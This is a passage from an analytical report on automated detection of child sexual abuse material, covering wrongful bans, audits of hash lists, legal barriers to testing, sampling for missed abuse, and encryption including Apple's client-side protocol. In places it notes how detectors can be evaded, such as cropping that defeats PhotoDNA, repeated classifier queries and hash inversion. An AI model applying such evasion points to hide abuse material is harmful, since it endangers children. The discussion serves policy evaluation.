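The software finds five more children, but the police reach four fewer. In the last column, the reports contain enough information for officers to recognise 80% of the urgent cases and take them first, so the same staff reach more than three times as many children. When officers choose at random and have no spare time, extra reports help only if they contain a higher share of urgent cases than the reports already in the queue.

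The problem has continued since the Stanford study. At the New Mexico trial in 2026, police and NCMEC testified that Meta's reporting of crimes against children was "deficient", according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*. Swedish police had to clear a five-year backlog in 2023, so a child who was ten when a report arrived could have been fifteen when an officer opened it.

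American law gives companies little reason to hold back a doubtful report. Section 2258A of the U.S. Code fines them for failing to report but not for sending reports that police cannot use. A company that is unsure can protect itself by reporting, which leaves the police with the extra work.

### Remedies

No single remedy would have worked in all the cases above.

| Remedy | Medical photograph | Hijacked account | Film still |
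|---|---|---|---|
| Review before reporting | Failed | No help, as the image does show abuse | Probably enough |
| Temporary restriction | Preserves the family's data | Preserves the data and stops the hijacker | Preserves the page |
| Reasons | Helpful, though the father guessed them | Needed, with the time and device of the upload | Needed |
| Appeal to a person | Works if that person sees the doctor's messages | Works if that person sees the login records | Works if that person can identify the film |
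| Restoration after police clearance | Returns the account | Returns the account | Not relevant |

Of these, only review before reporting can prevent a police search. But a Google employee should have reviewed Mark's photographs, and a Meta moderator upheld the ban on Ryan. Reviewers who could read the surrounding messages would make fewer of these mistakes, but they would also intrude more on everyone whose pictures the software flags. Asking the user for an explanation first would warn a real offender, and US law requires a company to report apparent CSAM as soon as reasonably possible after learning of it.

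Meta can disable an account permanently after a single post of child exploitation content. The Oversight Board noted that Meta has no option between a permanent ban for a very serious violation and its ordinary strike system, and suggested that a long but time-limited suspension may be fairer where there are mitigating factors. A temporary restriction would stop the user from sharing material, and the company would keep the account's contents. If the company also let the user receive email, the police could reach a suspect who has an innocent explanation.

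Making mistakes reversible can also help children. Suppose a company considers a permanent wrongful ban as bad as a missed image, so it acts only when abuse is more likely than not. If a short, reversible restriction does a tenth as much harm, the same weighing of harms lets the company impose one when the probability of abuse is above about 9%. The company would catch more abuse without doing more harm to innocent users than it considers justified.

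Privacy rules limit how long a company can keep the evidence. Most of the companies that reported to the European Commission keep detected CSAM for no more than 12 months, and Meta keeps data on users' appeals for 195 days. The letter telling Mark about the investigation came after ten months, and the film association sued after fourteen months. A company could pause deletion for anyone who has appealed or is under investigation, and delete the data when the case ends.

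German courts have gone furthest in requiring reasons. In *Mangels Anhörung unwirksame Löschung von Beiträgen in sozialen Netzwerken* (2026), a case unrelated to child abuse, the Munich appeal court (OLG München) held that Meta's old terms on removing posts and suspending accounts were invalid. It said that a company must tell users before it suspends an account, explain why, let them reply and then decide again. It also required the company to prove that it has a good reason for a permanent ban, but stressed that Meta remains free to delete criminal content. Advance notice would give a user who is really abusing a child time to destroy evidence. The Düsseldorf ruling fits such cases better, since it accepts reasons given immediately after the block.

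The company could explain its decision without showing the picture again. It could give the date and time of the upload, the device, the rule it applied, and whether the flag came from a hash match or a classifier. With these details, the woman in Texas would have known whether to defend her bikini picture, and the owner of a hijacked account would know that someone else had uploaded the file.

The Oversight Board wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing, and wants human review to take priority in borderline cases. The seriousness of a child abuse accusation is a good argument for offering a human review to everyone who disputes one. In 2023, Meta received about 254,500 appeals over such content in the EU. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 25 full-time employees, which Meta could easily afford. Whoever handles the appeal should not be the first reviewer and should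 not see the first verdict, since reviewers in the Dutch police experiment tended to agree with the votes they could see.

Courts offer a further check, but mostly to people with money or a business to protect. LHR's *OLG Frankfurt* (2026), written by the law firm that won the case, describes how an influencer with almost a million followers won an injunction 11 weeks after Meta first blocked the account without a specific reason. In the United States, a federal appeals court rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta had broken a contract by cancelling the site's account. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*, the court held that Meta was shielded by Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for publishing decisions. An American wrongly banned over a family photograph may therefore have no remedy except the company's own appeals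 process.

Restoring the two fathers' accounts after they were cleared would have put almost no burden on Google. The San Francisco investigator found that no crime had occurred, and the Houston detective had seen the paediatrician's messages. A company can reasonably object to restoring an account whenever police close a case, because its rules are stricter than the criminal law and police may close a case merely because they can't prove who uploaded a file. But after a finding like those in the fathers' cases, it should restore the account unless it can name another violation and let the user answer it. If it still refuses to keep the customer, it can at least return the photographs and emails unrelated to the accusation.

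## How outsiders can check a system they may not see

The two fathers knew that Google had made a mistake in their cases, but neither could find out how often it makes such mistakes. To measure that, an outsider would need access to the software, a set of images with reliable labels, and some knowledge of the traffic the company scans. Companies control the software and the traffic, and criminal law restricts the images because any test for missed abuse has to include pictures of abuse.

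### Who may hold the material

In the United States, section 2252A of title 18 makes it a crime to knowingly possess CSAM, with no exception for research. Someone who has fewer than three images has a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police, and let nobody else see them. This can protect a person who finds an image by accident, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs thousands. A company that reports a file to NCMEC must keep it for a year and may keep it longer to help prevent abuse. Companies therefore have the data needed to test their own software, which independent researchers lack.

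A Senate bill introduced in 2025, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for finding CSAM in AI training data, and would limit the liability of developers who follow them. The bill would help developers clean their own data, but it would not let outsiders test a detector.

EU law leaves more room for research. The 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish possession "without right", and its preamble allows states to create a legal defence for possession for scientific purposes. Germany exempts people doing official or professional duties or a task agreed with a public authority, so a German researcher will usually need a partner such as a prosecutor's office.

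Britain has just changed its law, but only for tests of whether an AI model can produce CSAM. Companies were previously "legally blocked" from running these tests or faced "significant legal risk", according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from AISI, the government institute that tests advanced AI models, explains that most developers relied on indirect and imperfect methods instead. It describes possession of CSAM as illegal "in all contexts", which is slightly too broad, as there are existing defences for the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, according to the UK Government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

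Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026. It allows a minister to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence, and to attach conditions, fees and fines. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but the choice of testers does not need their approval. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have made any regulations, and without them nobody could use the defence.

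Even then, it will not cover most of the tests discussed here. The Act defines testing as finding out whether a technology was made to create illegal material or could be used to create it. An authorised tester could check whether an image generator's safety filter works, but the definition would not cover a university running real abuse images through a company's classifier to see how many it misses.

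### Testing with legal pictures

Outsiders can test some parts of a system's performance without illegal images. Because a perceptual hash doesn't depend on what a picture shows, cropping should defeat it about as easily on photographs of cheerleaders as on abuse images. The number of false matches depends much more on which pictures are used, as the gap between the face-photograph study and Apple's own test showed.

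Researchers can use legal pictures to measure a classifier's false positive rate, but not its recall. A high score on adult pornography does not show that the classifier would recognise the abuse of a child. To measure false positives, a researcher could ask several hundred parents to donate beach and birthday photographs, run them through the classifier and count how many it flags. The researcher would have to leave out any picture that a court might consider sexual, which would exclude some of the hardest cases, including medical ones.

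The main obstacle to such a test is lack of access. Microsoft restricts PhotoDNA, and Google shares its classifier only with certain partners. Criminal law explains why outsiders have not measured how much abuse these systems miss, but it is a weak justification for the shortage of independent figures on false flags.

Auditors can also test a live service with harmless pictures. NCMEC could commission a few hundred photographs, of chairs for example, and add their hashes to its list. An auditor would then upload copies, some of them compressed or cropped, from test accounts. The results would show whether the service scans a particular feature, how soon it adopts new hashes, and how much editing defeats a match. The company would have to know about the test so that it didn't report the auditor as an offender. But it should not know which pictures were included, because it could then make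 sure that they always matched.

### Sending the test to the data

Another solution is for a researcher to write a program and a plan for analysing the results, then have an organisation that is allowed to hold the images run the program and return only totals. Such arrangements are possible, since Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on Australian police images, and Rottier and colleagues had Dutch police officers classify files for their experiment.

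One such test could settle much of the argument over PhotoDNA. Outsiders would choose a million innocent photographs of children, and NCMEC would compare their hashes with the 9 million or so on a real list. It would publish only the number of pairs at each distance. At 100 million comparisons a second, the 9 trillion comparisons would take 25 hours. If no photograph came within the threshold, the rule of three would put the false match rate for such pictures below 3 in a million, far lower than the 1 in 2,200 estimated from the celebrity portraits. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had sought this kind of help without success when they submitted their paper.

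The outsider still has to trust the host's labels and trust that the host ran the program as agreed. A host that dislikes the results can also decline the next request. Registering the plan in advance would at least make an unpublished result easy to notice.

Britain considered making such tests part of its regulation. Ofcom can order a service to use accredited detection technology, which must meet minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* in December 2024 proposed an audit of every product, with independent performance testing as a possible second stage. Ofcom's *Public technology accreditation feasibility study report* called this testing the most technically complex and costly part of the scheme because it needs secure datasets and facilities. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026),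 Ofcom advised the government in May 2026 to adopt the audit but not to require independent testing for now, citing legal, technical and cost concerns.

Ofcom's *Draft minimum standards of accuracy* would assess products on technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Such an audit can reveal that a developer never tested its classifier on dark-skinned children, or has not retrained it for three years. But the auditors examine the developer's evidence and don't measure accuracy themselves. A product could therefore meet the minimum standard because the developer's test set was too easy and the auditors didn't notice.

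The government published its final standards, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*, UK Government (2026), on 4 September. Until then, Ofcom could not use its power to issue notices. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report* (2026) records that Ofcom had issued none by February because the standards did not exist.

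Ofcom is understandably concerned about cost. The expensive part is building a secure facility, but several regulators could share one, and NCMEC and police forces already have secure premises and labelled images.

### The audit of NCMEC's list

In 2023 NCMEC hired an outside company, Concentrix, which moderates content for large corporations, to check every image and video on its hash list against the federal definition of child pornography. The attestation letter, Concentrix (2024), calls this the first audit of any CSAM hash list.

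Nine moderators worked at an NCMEC office in Rochester, New York, from 16 October to 8 December 2023. Two of them independently reviewed each of 213,037 images and 325,885 videos. They took exception to 59 of the 538,922 files:

| Reason | Files |
|---|---|
| Did not meet the federal definition | 50 |
| Cartoon or anime that did not meet the definition | 5 |
| Damaged video that would not play | 2 |
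| Sexual content, but the person might be an adult | 2 |

That is about one file in 9,100. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

This is good evidence that the list contains few glaring mistakes. It is weaker evidence about borderline pictures, partly because the moderators had little time. Nine people made nearly 1.08 million reviews in eight weeks, or about 3,000 each per working day. Concentrix states that they spent 40% to 65% of their week reviewing. With eight-hour days, that leaves four to six seconds per file, and most of the files were videos. A moderator can recognise the rape of a small child in that time, but can't decide whether someone is 17 or 19.

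The moderators also knew NCMEC's assessment of each file, since their task was to agree or disagree with it. They disagreed on about 0.01% of files, while the Dutch police reviewers disagreed on about 2.9% even when they could see earlier votes. NCMEC's list probably contains much clearer cases than the Dutch sample, but some of the difference may come from the moderators' reluctance to contradict three earlier reviewers. NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* says that the auditors used NCMEC's own review system and protocols.

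A second audit could measure how many wrong entries the reviewers overlook. NCMEC could mix in several hundred legal pictures of young-looking adults and count how many the auditors reject. Or it could use the two independent reviews. If the first reviewer rejects a files, the second rejects b, and both reject the same m files, then:

estimated wrong entries = a × b / m

Suppose each reviewer had rejected 40 files, and 21 of those were the same. Together they would have rejected 59 different files, but the formula estimates 76 wrong entries in total, so about 17 would remain on the list. If the same difficult pictures misled both reviewers, the true number would be higher. Concentrix must have had the figures for this calculation, but its letter gives only the combined total.

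The audit covered the list as it stood in 2023, under American law. The list changes constantly, so a single audit soon goes out of date. An audit of the list also does not measure how often an innocent photograph accidentally matches a correct entry.

### Searching LAION-5B without looking

Outsiders have carried out one large search for CSAM without viewing the pictures. They searched LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5 billion links to web images, with captions, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory described the search in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023).

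Because the dataset contains links and not pictures, Thiel could study it without possessing any CSAM. The search combined several steps:

1. LAION had already given each entry a score for how likely it was to be unsafe, so Thiel could start with the entries that scored highest.
2. Thiel sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, which compared the pictures with hashes of known material.
3. LAION had also published the pictures' embeddings. Thiel used those of confirmed matches to find similar pictures that might not be on any hash list.
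4. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully handle such material, checked the suspected images.

Thiel found 3,226 entries that were suspected CSAM, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset.

These figures prove that the dataset contained abuse images, which was enough to justify withdrawing it. They don't show how many it contained, because many links no longer worked, PhotoDNA recognises only listed pictures, and the search concentrated on entries that LAION's own software had rated unsafe. Before releasing a cleaned version in August 2024, LAION removed 2,236 links that matched lists from the Canadian centre, the Internet Watch Foundation and Stanford. These included the 1,008 confirmed earlier, so the first search had confirmed less than half of the links later removed.

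The method also depended on anyone being able to download LAION's links, scores and embeddings. A messaging company publishes nothing comparable about its customers' pictures, and could not do so without compromising their privacy.

### Checking a sample of the flags

The cheapest way to check precision would be for a regulator with legal authority to view the material to have its own analysts judge a random sample of a company's flags. If the analysts confirmed 870 of 1,000 flags, the estimated precision would be 87%, give or take about two percentage points. That margin would be about the same whether the company had raised ten thousand flags or ten million.

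The sample must come from all the flags the software raised, because a sample of the reports sent to NCMEC would leave out every mistake that the company's reviewers had already caught. The analysts should not know the company's verdict, and some unflagged pictures should be mixed in so that the analysts don't confirm everything out of habit.

Such a sample measures only precision. To calculate the false positive rate, the regulator would also need to know how many items the company scanned.

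### The form that no company used

The EU tried to get comparable figures from every company by prescribing a form. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916* (2024) sets out what services must report under the interim regulation. It asks for separate figures on known material, new material and grooming, and defines the error rate as:

error rate = flags that human reviewers reject / all automatic flags

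This would have prevented Meta from counting only successful appeals and LinkedIn from dividing zero by zero. The form also includes questions about how many images and videos the company processed, how many complaints it received about each type of flag, whether it reviews every flag or only a sample, and whether an independent party vetted its plans.

This definition can understate errors, however, because a company need not review every match with known material. Suppose its software flags 100,000 images, employees review 1,000 of them, and they reject 50. The error rate on the form would be 0.05%, although reviewers rejected 5% of the images they saw. The European Commission also asks for the number of flags reviewed, so readers can calculate the second rate themselves.

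For grooming, the form combines accounts that solicited a child with accounts that were solicited as a child, so suspected offenders and their possible victims are in the same total. It records the amount of text scanned in bytes, which nobody can convert into a number of conversations. It has no field for missed abuse or for the number of images each technology processed. Without that image count, an outsider could not calculate the classifier's false positive rate if the company ran it on only some images.

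None of the five companies used the form for 2024. According to the European Commission, they argued that it became available only towards the end of the reporting period. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 26 November 2024 and took effect 20 days later, and the reports were due by 31 January. A company that had not kept separate records for each technology could hardly recreate them in six weeks. But the late timing doesn't excuse the other omissions. Microsoft and LinkedIn, for instance, reported the volume of content they had scanned, and the other three did not. The Commission concluded that the companies had failed to comply with their obligation.

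The missing figures mattered because the law required the Commission to assess whether the interim regulation was proportionate, meaning whether protecting children justified the intrusion on everyone else. The Commission found the available data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer". The companies had not said whether they used the least intrusive technology available, or whether they had carried out the data protection assessments that EU law may require. Member states' figures on children identified and offenders convicted were also incomplete.

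The European Commission nevertheless added that there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". If the data are too poor to show that scanning is proportionate, they are also too poor to show that it isn't, so the lack of such indications is weak evidence. The Commission's refusal to set a minimum number of rescued children is easier to defend. Still, judging proportionality requires at least rough estimates of how many innocent people the system flags and how many children it helps, and the Commission had neither.

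### Looking for what the system missed

When the software wrongly flags an item, it leaves a record, and somebody may look at the item. An image it misses stays among billions of harmless ones. Random sampling can find missed images in principle, but the number of items that analysts would have to view depends on how many the system misses.

The table shows how many unflagged private items analysts would have to view to find 100 abusive ones that the system missed, enough for an estimate accurate to within about 20%. The figures are based on Microsoft's 2024 traffic, in which the company found about one abusive item in 370,000.

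| If Microsoft's recall was | Items missed in the year | Items to review to find 100 of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 234,000 | 4.1 million |
| 50% | 26,000 | 37 million |
| 90% | 2,900 | 330 million |
| 99% | 260 | 3.7 billion |

A system's performance becomes harder to prove as the system improves. To prove 99% recall, analysts would have to view more than a third of everything the service carried.

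A classifier can reduce the work. Analysts look at many of the items that scored just below the threshold and only a few of those with low scores, then correct for the difference. If they checked one in ten items with a certain range of scores, each abusive item they found there would stand for ten. In an invented example, a service has a billion unflagged items, and analysts check 10,000 from each of three groups:

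| Classifier's score | Items | Abuse found in 10,000 | Estimated missed items | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 50 | 500 | 370 to 660 |
| Middling | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 25 to 5,600 |
| Low | 990 million | 0 | 0 | 0 to 300,000 |

The 30,000 checks would take one person about two weeks at ten seconds each. A purely random sample of the same size would most likely contain no missed items, even if the service had missed 1,500.

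The weighted sample gives a good estimate for the first group, which could help a company decide whether to lower its threshold. But nearly all the uncertainty is in the last group, which also contains any kind of abuse that the classifier systematically misses. A single abusive image among the 10,000 low-scoring items in the sample would add 99,000 to the estimate. To show that the group contained no more than 3,000 missed items, analysts would have to check about a million items from it and find no abuse.

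Choosing the sample with a different tool from the one under test helps to find images that the tested tool missed. A second classifier, trained by another company on other images, would give high scores to some of them. User complaints and police cases can also reveal missed images. Wilde's argument that nobody can measure errors on undiscovered material is strongest for abuse that all of these sources miss.

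Outsiders can sometimes find known material that a system missed without the company's help. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory ran images from public Twitter posts through PhotoDNA and found dozens of known abuse images that Twitter should have blocked. The test revealed a fault in Twitter's system, but this method cannot detect copies edited too heavily for PhotoDNA to recognise, and it works only on public posts.

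### Proving which list a service uses

Some critics worry more about deliberate misuse than about accidental errors. A government could press a company to add the hash of a protest poster to its list, and the users flagged as a result could not find out why. Outsiders cannot check the list themselves because it has to stay secret, and even if they saw it, they could not tell from the hashes which images it covered.

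Cryptography can partly solve this problem. A program computes an exact hash of every entry on the list, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one short value, called the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. Child protection organisations that have checked the list can publish and sign its root, and the company can then show that its own list has the same one. Apple planned something similar for its abandoned system, which would have included only hashes supplied by at least two organisations in different countries. Apple would have published the root so that users could compare it with the one on their phones.

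Checking the list is harder when it is on a company's server, where users cannot inspect it. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) describes protocols that use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A service could use these protocols to prove that several named organisations had approved every entry, or that a particular harmless picture was not on the list. A third protocol would guarantee that a user eventually learns of a false match.

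Such proofs would make it much harder to secretly add a protest poster to the list. They do not show that the approved entries are CSAM. A proof will still succeed if two organisations have both listed the same picture of a young-looking adult, perhaps because one copied it from the other. The proofs also do not measure how often unrelated pictures match. They would work best alongside an audit like the one Concentrix carried out. The auditor could sign the root of the list it examined, so that anyone could later check whether the list had changed.

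### What has to stay secret

Companies have two good reasons for keeping parts of these systems secret. An offender who can run the software at home can alter a picture until it no longer triggers a flag. The images also record the abuse of real people, many of whom do not want more strangers to see them. Even a careful audit requires people to view such images, and the Concentrix moderators did so more than a million times.

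The case for secrecy is strongest for the images and hash lists. An offender with a copy of the list could find out which pictures they could trade without triggering a match. Anish Athalye also showed in *Inverting PhotoDNA* (2021) that a neural network can turn PhotoDNA hashes back into rough thumbnails of the original pictures.

The case for secrecy is weaker for hashing algorithms than for classifiers. Meta has published PDQ's code and a recommended threshold, and Steinebach's published tests show that a small crop often defeats PhotoDNA. PhotoDNA's code leaked despite being kept secret, and the secrecy has made independent testing rarer. Classifiers deserve more protection, because someone who can query one without limit can search for the smallest change that lowers a picture's score. A company could let researchers submit a fixed set of pictures and give them only the total number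 flagged.

Publishing a classifier's overall error rate would probably help offenders little. If a service caught only 40% of new abuse images and its errors were independent, an offender who sent ten would still have a 99.4% chance of at least one flag. Publishing which kinds of picture the classifier misses would be more dangerous, so that breakdown should go only to a regulator. But companies could safely publish how many items each technology scanned, how many it flagged, how many of those a person reviewed, and how many the reviewer rejected. Google already publishes how many hash matches its reviewers reject, and it is hard to see how an offender could use that.

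## Encryption and the dispute over scanning private messages

Every detector described so far has to read what people send, and end-to-end encryption prevents that. When someone sends a photograph through an encrypted app, their phone scrambles it with a key that only the sender's and recipient's devices hold, and the company's server passes on what looks like random data. A hash of that data won't match any on a list of known abuse images, and even two copies of the same photograph look different once encrypted, because the phones use a new key each time. Classifiers and software that detects grooming can't analyse the scrambled pictures and text either.

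The company's recall for the content of messages therefore falls to zero, but so does its false positive rate. Google could not have flagged the San Francisco father's photographs if it had been unable to see them.

The operator of an encrypted service can still see some data, such as who writes to whom, how often, and any unencrypted profile pictures. WhatsApp has encrypted all messages since 2016, yet it still files reports. According to the European Commission, Czechia received 22,580 reports in 2024, including 620 from WhatsApp, 11,857 from Instagram and 4,461 from Facebook. WhatsApp's small share is weak evidence of how much abuse its users commit.

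### What a company can still do

A company that keeps the encryption has four main options, and each makes different mistakes.

| Method | What it can find | Whom it wrongly flags | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-side scanning | Known images, and new ones if it includes a classifier | The same people as scanning on a server | Whatever its list or model doesn't recognise |
| Account signals | Unusual patterns of contact | Coaches, teachers, popular teenagers | Offenders who behave like ordinary users |
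| User reports | Messages a recipient chooses to show | Targets of malicious or mistaken complaints | Willing trades between offenders, and children who stay silent |
| Warnings on the device | Nudity sent to or by a child | Senders of beach or medical pictures | Trades between adults, and children who ignore the warning |

Client-side scanning checks content on the user's own device, before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. It can use the same hash or classifier as a server, so its error rates should be similar. Human review is harder to reconcile with encryption. Suppose devices flag 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 are innocent. If every flagged picture goes to a reviewer, the reviewer sees 1,000 innocent pictures that encryption was supposed to keep private. If none do, nobody can catch the mistakes before the company acts on them. A scanner could instead block flagged pictures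 without reporting them, but then the police would not learn about real offenders.

Services can analyze account signals without reading messages, but these signals are weak evidence. The European Commission, citing a 2022 survey of companies, states that the companies do not consider such data an effective way to detect CSAM. Suppose 10,000 of a service's 10 million users share abuse material, and software that looks only at contact patterns catches half of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 5,000 offenders and 99,900 innocent people, for a precision of about 5%. A flag this unreliable might justify stopping an account from writing to children it has no connection with, because a mistake would do little harm. A report to the police would need stronger evidence, and the company would have no image to include in it.

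User reports work on encrypted services because the recipient's phone has already decrypted the message and can forward a copy to moderators. The moderators judge the real conversation, so false positives should be fairly rare after review. The weakness is that abuse can go unreported. Child Safety in Europe's *Myth Busting & Facts on the Proposed Regulation on Child Sexual Abuse* (2025) cites a study in which 83% of young people aged 11 to 17 who had been sexually assaulted by a peer had told nobody. The study covered assaults rather than messages, but shame and threats keep children quiet online too. Adults who willingly trade abuse images also have no reason to report each other.

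Apple's Communication Safety tool looks for nudity in pictures that a child's phone sends or receives, and warns the child. Apple first planned to notify the parents of children under 13 as well, but dropped that plan after critics objected that it could expose a gay child, for example, to a hostile parent. The software would have made the same errors either way, but a false or unwelcome flag does far less harm if only the child sees it. The tool also has a different purpose from the scanning that governments want. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a commenter who points out that Apple's tool tries to keep nudity away from children, whereas the EU proposal is supposed to catch adults who share CSAM.

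### Apple's protocol

Apple's plan of August 2021 was an elaborate attempt to scan on the device while revealing almost nothing to the company. It covered photographs that a phone was about to upload to iCloud, Apple's storage service, and did not cover messages. The design had six steps:

1. Apple takes the hashes supplied by child protection organisations and blinds them, which means scrambling each one with a secret number that never leaves its servers. Every iPhone receives the same blinded list, and neither the phone nor its owner can read it.
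2. Before uploading a photograph, the phone computes its NeuralHash. The hash points to one position in the blinded list, and the phone combines the entry there with the hash to make an encryption key.
3. The phone puts the hash and a low-resolution copy of the photograph into an encrypted "safety voucher" and uploads the voucher with the photograph. It does this for every photograph and never learns whether one matched.
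4. Apple's server uses the secret number to try to open each voucher. It can work out the key only if the photograph's hash is the one behind that entry in the list. Otherwise the voucher stays locked.
5. Behind this outer layer is a second locked layer, along with one share of the key to it. Apple needs about 30 shares from the same account to rebuild that key.
6. Once it has them, Apple can view the low-resolution copies of the matching photographs, and no others. The second hash and the human review described earlier would follow.

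Step 5 uses a technique called secret sharing. If the threshold were two, the phone could draw a straight line, make the key the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and put one point from the line into each voucher. One point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Two points fix the line and therefore the key. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses a curve that takes 30 points to fix:

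f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₂₉x²⁹

Phones would also have sent some dummy vouchers, which the server could open but which contained no usable share. Apple therefore could not have told how many real matches an account below the threshold had.

This secrecy would have made the system hard to evaluate. Apple could not have looked at matches below the threshold to see how many were wrong, so it would have had to rely on tests it ran before launch.

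### The objections and the withdrawal

Most critics accepted that the cryptography would do what Apple claimed, but objected to what it would be used for. They mainly feared the misuse described earlier, in which a government makes a company add other pictures to its list. Apple replied that it would refuse, and pointed to its rule that every hash must come from organisations in two countries. The rule is a stronger safeguard than the promise to refuse, because a company that sells phones in a country has to obey that country's laws or leave, and Apple could hardly promise in advance to abandon a large market.

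Critics also asked why Apple needed to scan photographs on its customers' phones. Apple held the encryption keys to most iCloud photographs in 2021 and could have scanned them on its servers, as other companies did. Scanning on the phone made most sense if Apple intended to give up those keys later.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photographs. It later said that scanning everyone's stored data would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to broader surveillance. Customers who turn on the encryption now have the privacy that the protocol was meant to preserve during detection, but their photographs are not scanned for abuse material.

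The plan also exposed a conflict between letting outsiders inspect a detector and keeping it hard to evade. Client-side scanning puts the detector on users' devices, where people can study how it works and use that knowledge to hide abuse from it or make it flag innocent pictures. A detector on a company's server is easier to protect but, like the hash lists discussed earlier, harder for outsiders to check.

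### The fall in reports from messaging services

Figures that NCMEC gave the European Commission show that reports fell when a large service adopted encryption, as would be expected if encryption stops detection.

| NCMEC reports concerning the EU | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From chat, messaging and email services | 1,015,200 | 831,700 | 344,200 |
| From social media and gaming platforms | 325,800 | 351,700 | 393,500 |
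| All reports | 1,503,400 | 1,343,900 | 950,800 |
| Images, videos and other files in them | 5.24 million | 3.44 million | 2.65 million |

Reports from messaging services fell by 66% in two years. NCMEC attributes the drop in 2024 partly to services that have moved to end-to-end encryption and stopped detecting abuse.

Meta is a likely source of the fall in reports because it began encrypting Messenger chats by default in December 2023. In 2024, the number of items it acted on in the EU fell by 58%, from 3.6 million to 1.5 million, while reports from all messaging services fell by 59%. The two figures count different things, but their similarity suggests that Meta accounts for most of the fall.

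However, encryption on Messenger can't explain declines from before it started, and more than a quarter of the two-year fall came in 2023. That year, reports concerning Hungary fell from 109,434 to 25,643, and those concerning Poland from 235,310 to 108,800. Their combined fall of about 210,000 was larger than that of the EU as a whole, while reports concerning France and Romania rose. A video that goes viral in one country and then fades could produce such a pattern, as could a change in how one company reports.

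Four other explanations might account for part of the fall in 2024:

- NCMEC's decision to let companies bundle viral reports should have raised the number of files per report, and it did. Leaving out grooming reports, many of which may contain no files, the average rose from 2.6 to 3.1. At the 2023 average, the files sent in 2024 would have filled about 166,000 more reports, roughly a third of the fall in reports other than grooming. Bundling could account for more than this if companies also left out duplicate files.
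- Companies may have filed reports under a different type of service. But all other categories together grew by only about 94,000 reports, less than a fifth of what messaging services lost.
- Companies may have had less to scan. Microsoft processed 18% fewer items worldwide in 2024 and found 36% fewer abusive items from the EU, on services that it could still read.
- Offenders may have shared less. Nothing else in the figures points that way. Reports from social media rose, and grooming reports more than tripled, though a new American reporting duty explains some of that.

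The interim regulation applied throughout both years, so the law did not cause the change in reports. Reports halved in France but rose by 14% in Germany in 2024. Encryption could still explain the difference, because most Germans already used WhatsApp and a change to Messenger would have affected them less than people in France.

Encryption is probably the largest single cause of the fall in reports in 2024, with bundling second, but it was not the main cause in 2023. It therefore does not explain the whole drop from 1,015,200 to 344,200. The number of children police failed to find as a result is unknown and could be small or large, because many of the missing reports would have concerned viral copies of old files and a few a child in danger.

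### The case for scanning encrypted messages

Child-protection groups support scanning private messages because abuse takes place there. According to Child Safety in Europe, two-thirds of children who received sexually explicit material online received it in private messages, and offenders move conversations to encrypted apps to avoid detection. The group argues that children shown in traded abuse images also have a right to privacy, which each new copy violates. It also argues that client-side scanning doesn't break encryption, because the check happens before the message enters the encrypted channel, and points out that WhatsApp already detects malicious links without reading messages on its servers.

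The comparison with malware leaves out who receives the result. A malware check warns the person it protects, whereas a CSAM check treats the phone's owner as a possible suspect and has to inform somebody else if it is to lead to an arrest. Child Safety in Europe also claims that Apple already uses such scanning to flag CSAM and grooming conversations, but elsewhere it describes Apple's tools as flagging nudity on children's devices.

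The central argument still holds after these corrections. User reports and warnings can help a child who recognises the danger. They do nothing when two men exchange videos of an infant, because the infant can't report it and the men won't. People who oppose client-side scanning have to accept that some of this abuse will go undetected.

### The case against it

Security researchers worry mainly about the capability itself, because once every phone can search its owner's messages, a government can search for other material just by changing what the phones look for. A group of researchers argued in 2021 that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Breyer (2026), a campaigner and former member of the European Parliament, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight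 Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists urged the EU on 1 December 2026 to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

Child Safety in Europe replies that detection software serves a single purpose and would be "extremely difficult and costly" to repurpose. It adds that a new EU agency would control the databases, that a court or independent authority would have to approve each order, and that governments can already buy spyware such as Pegasus.

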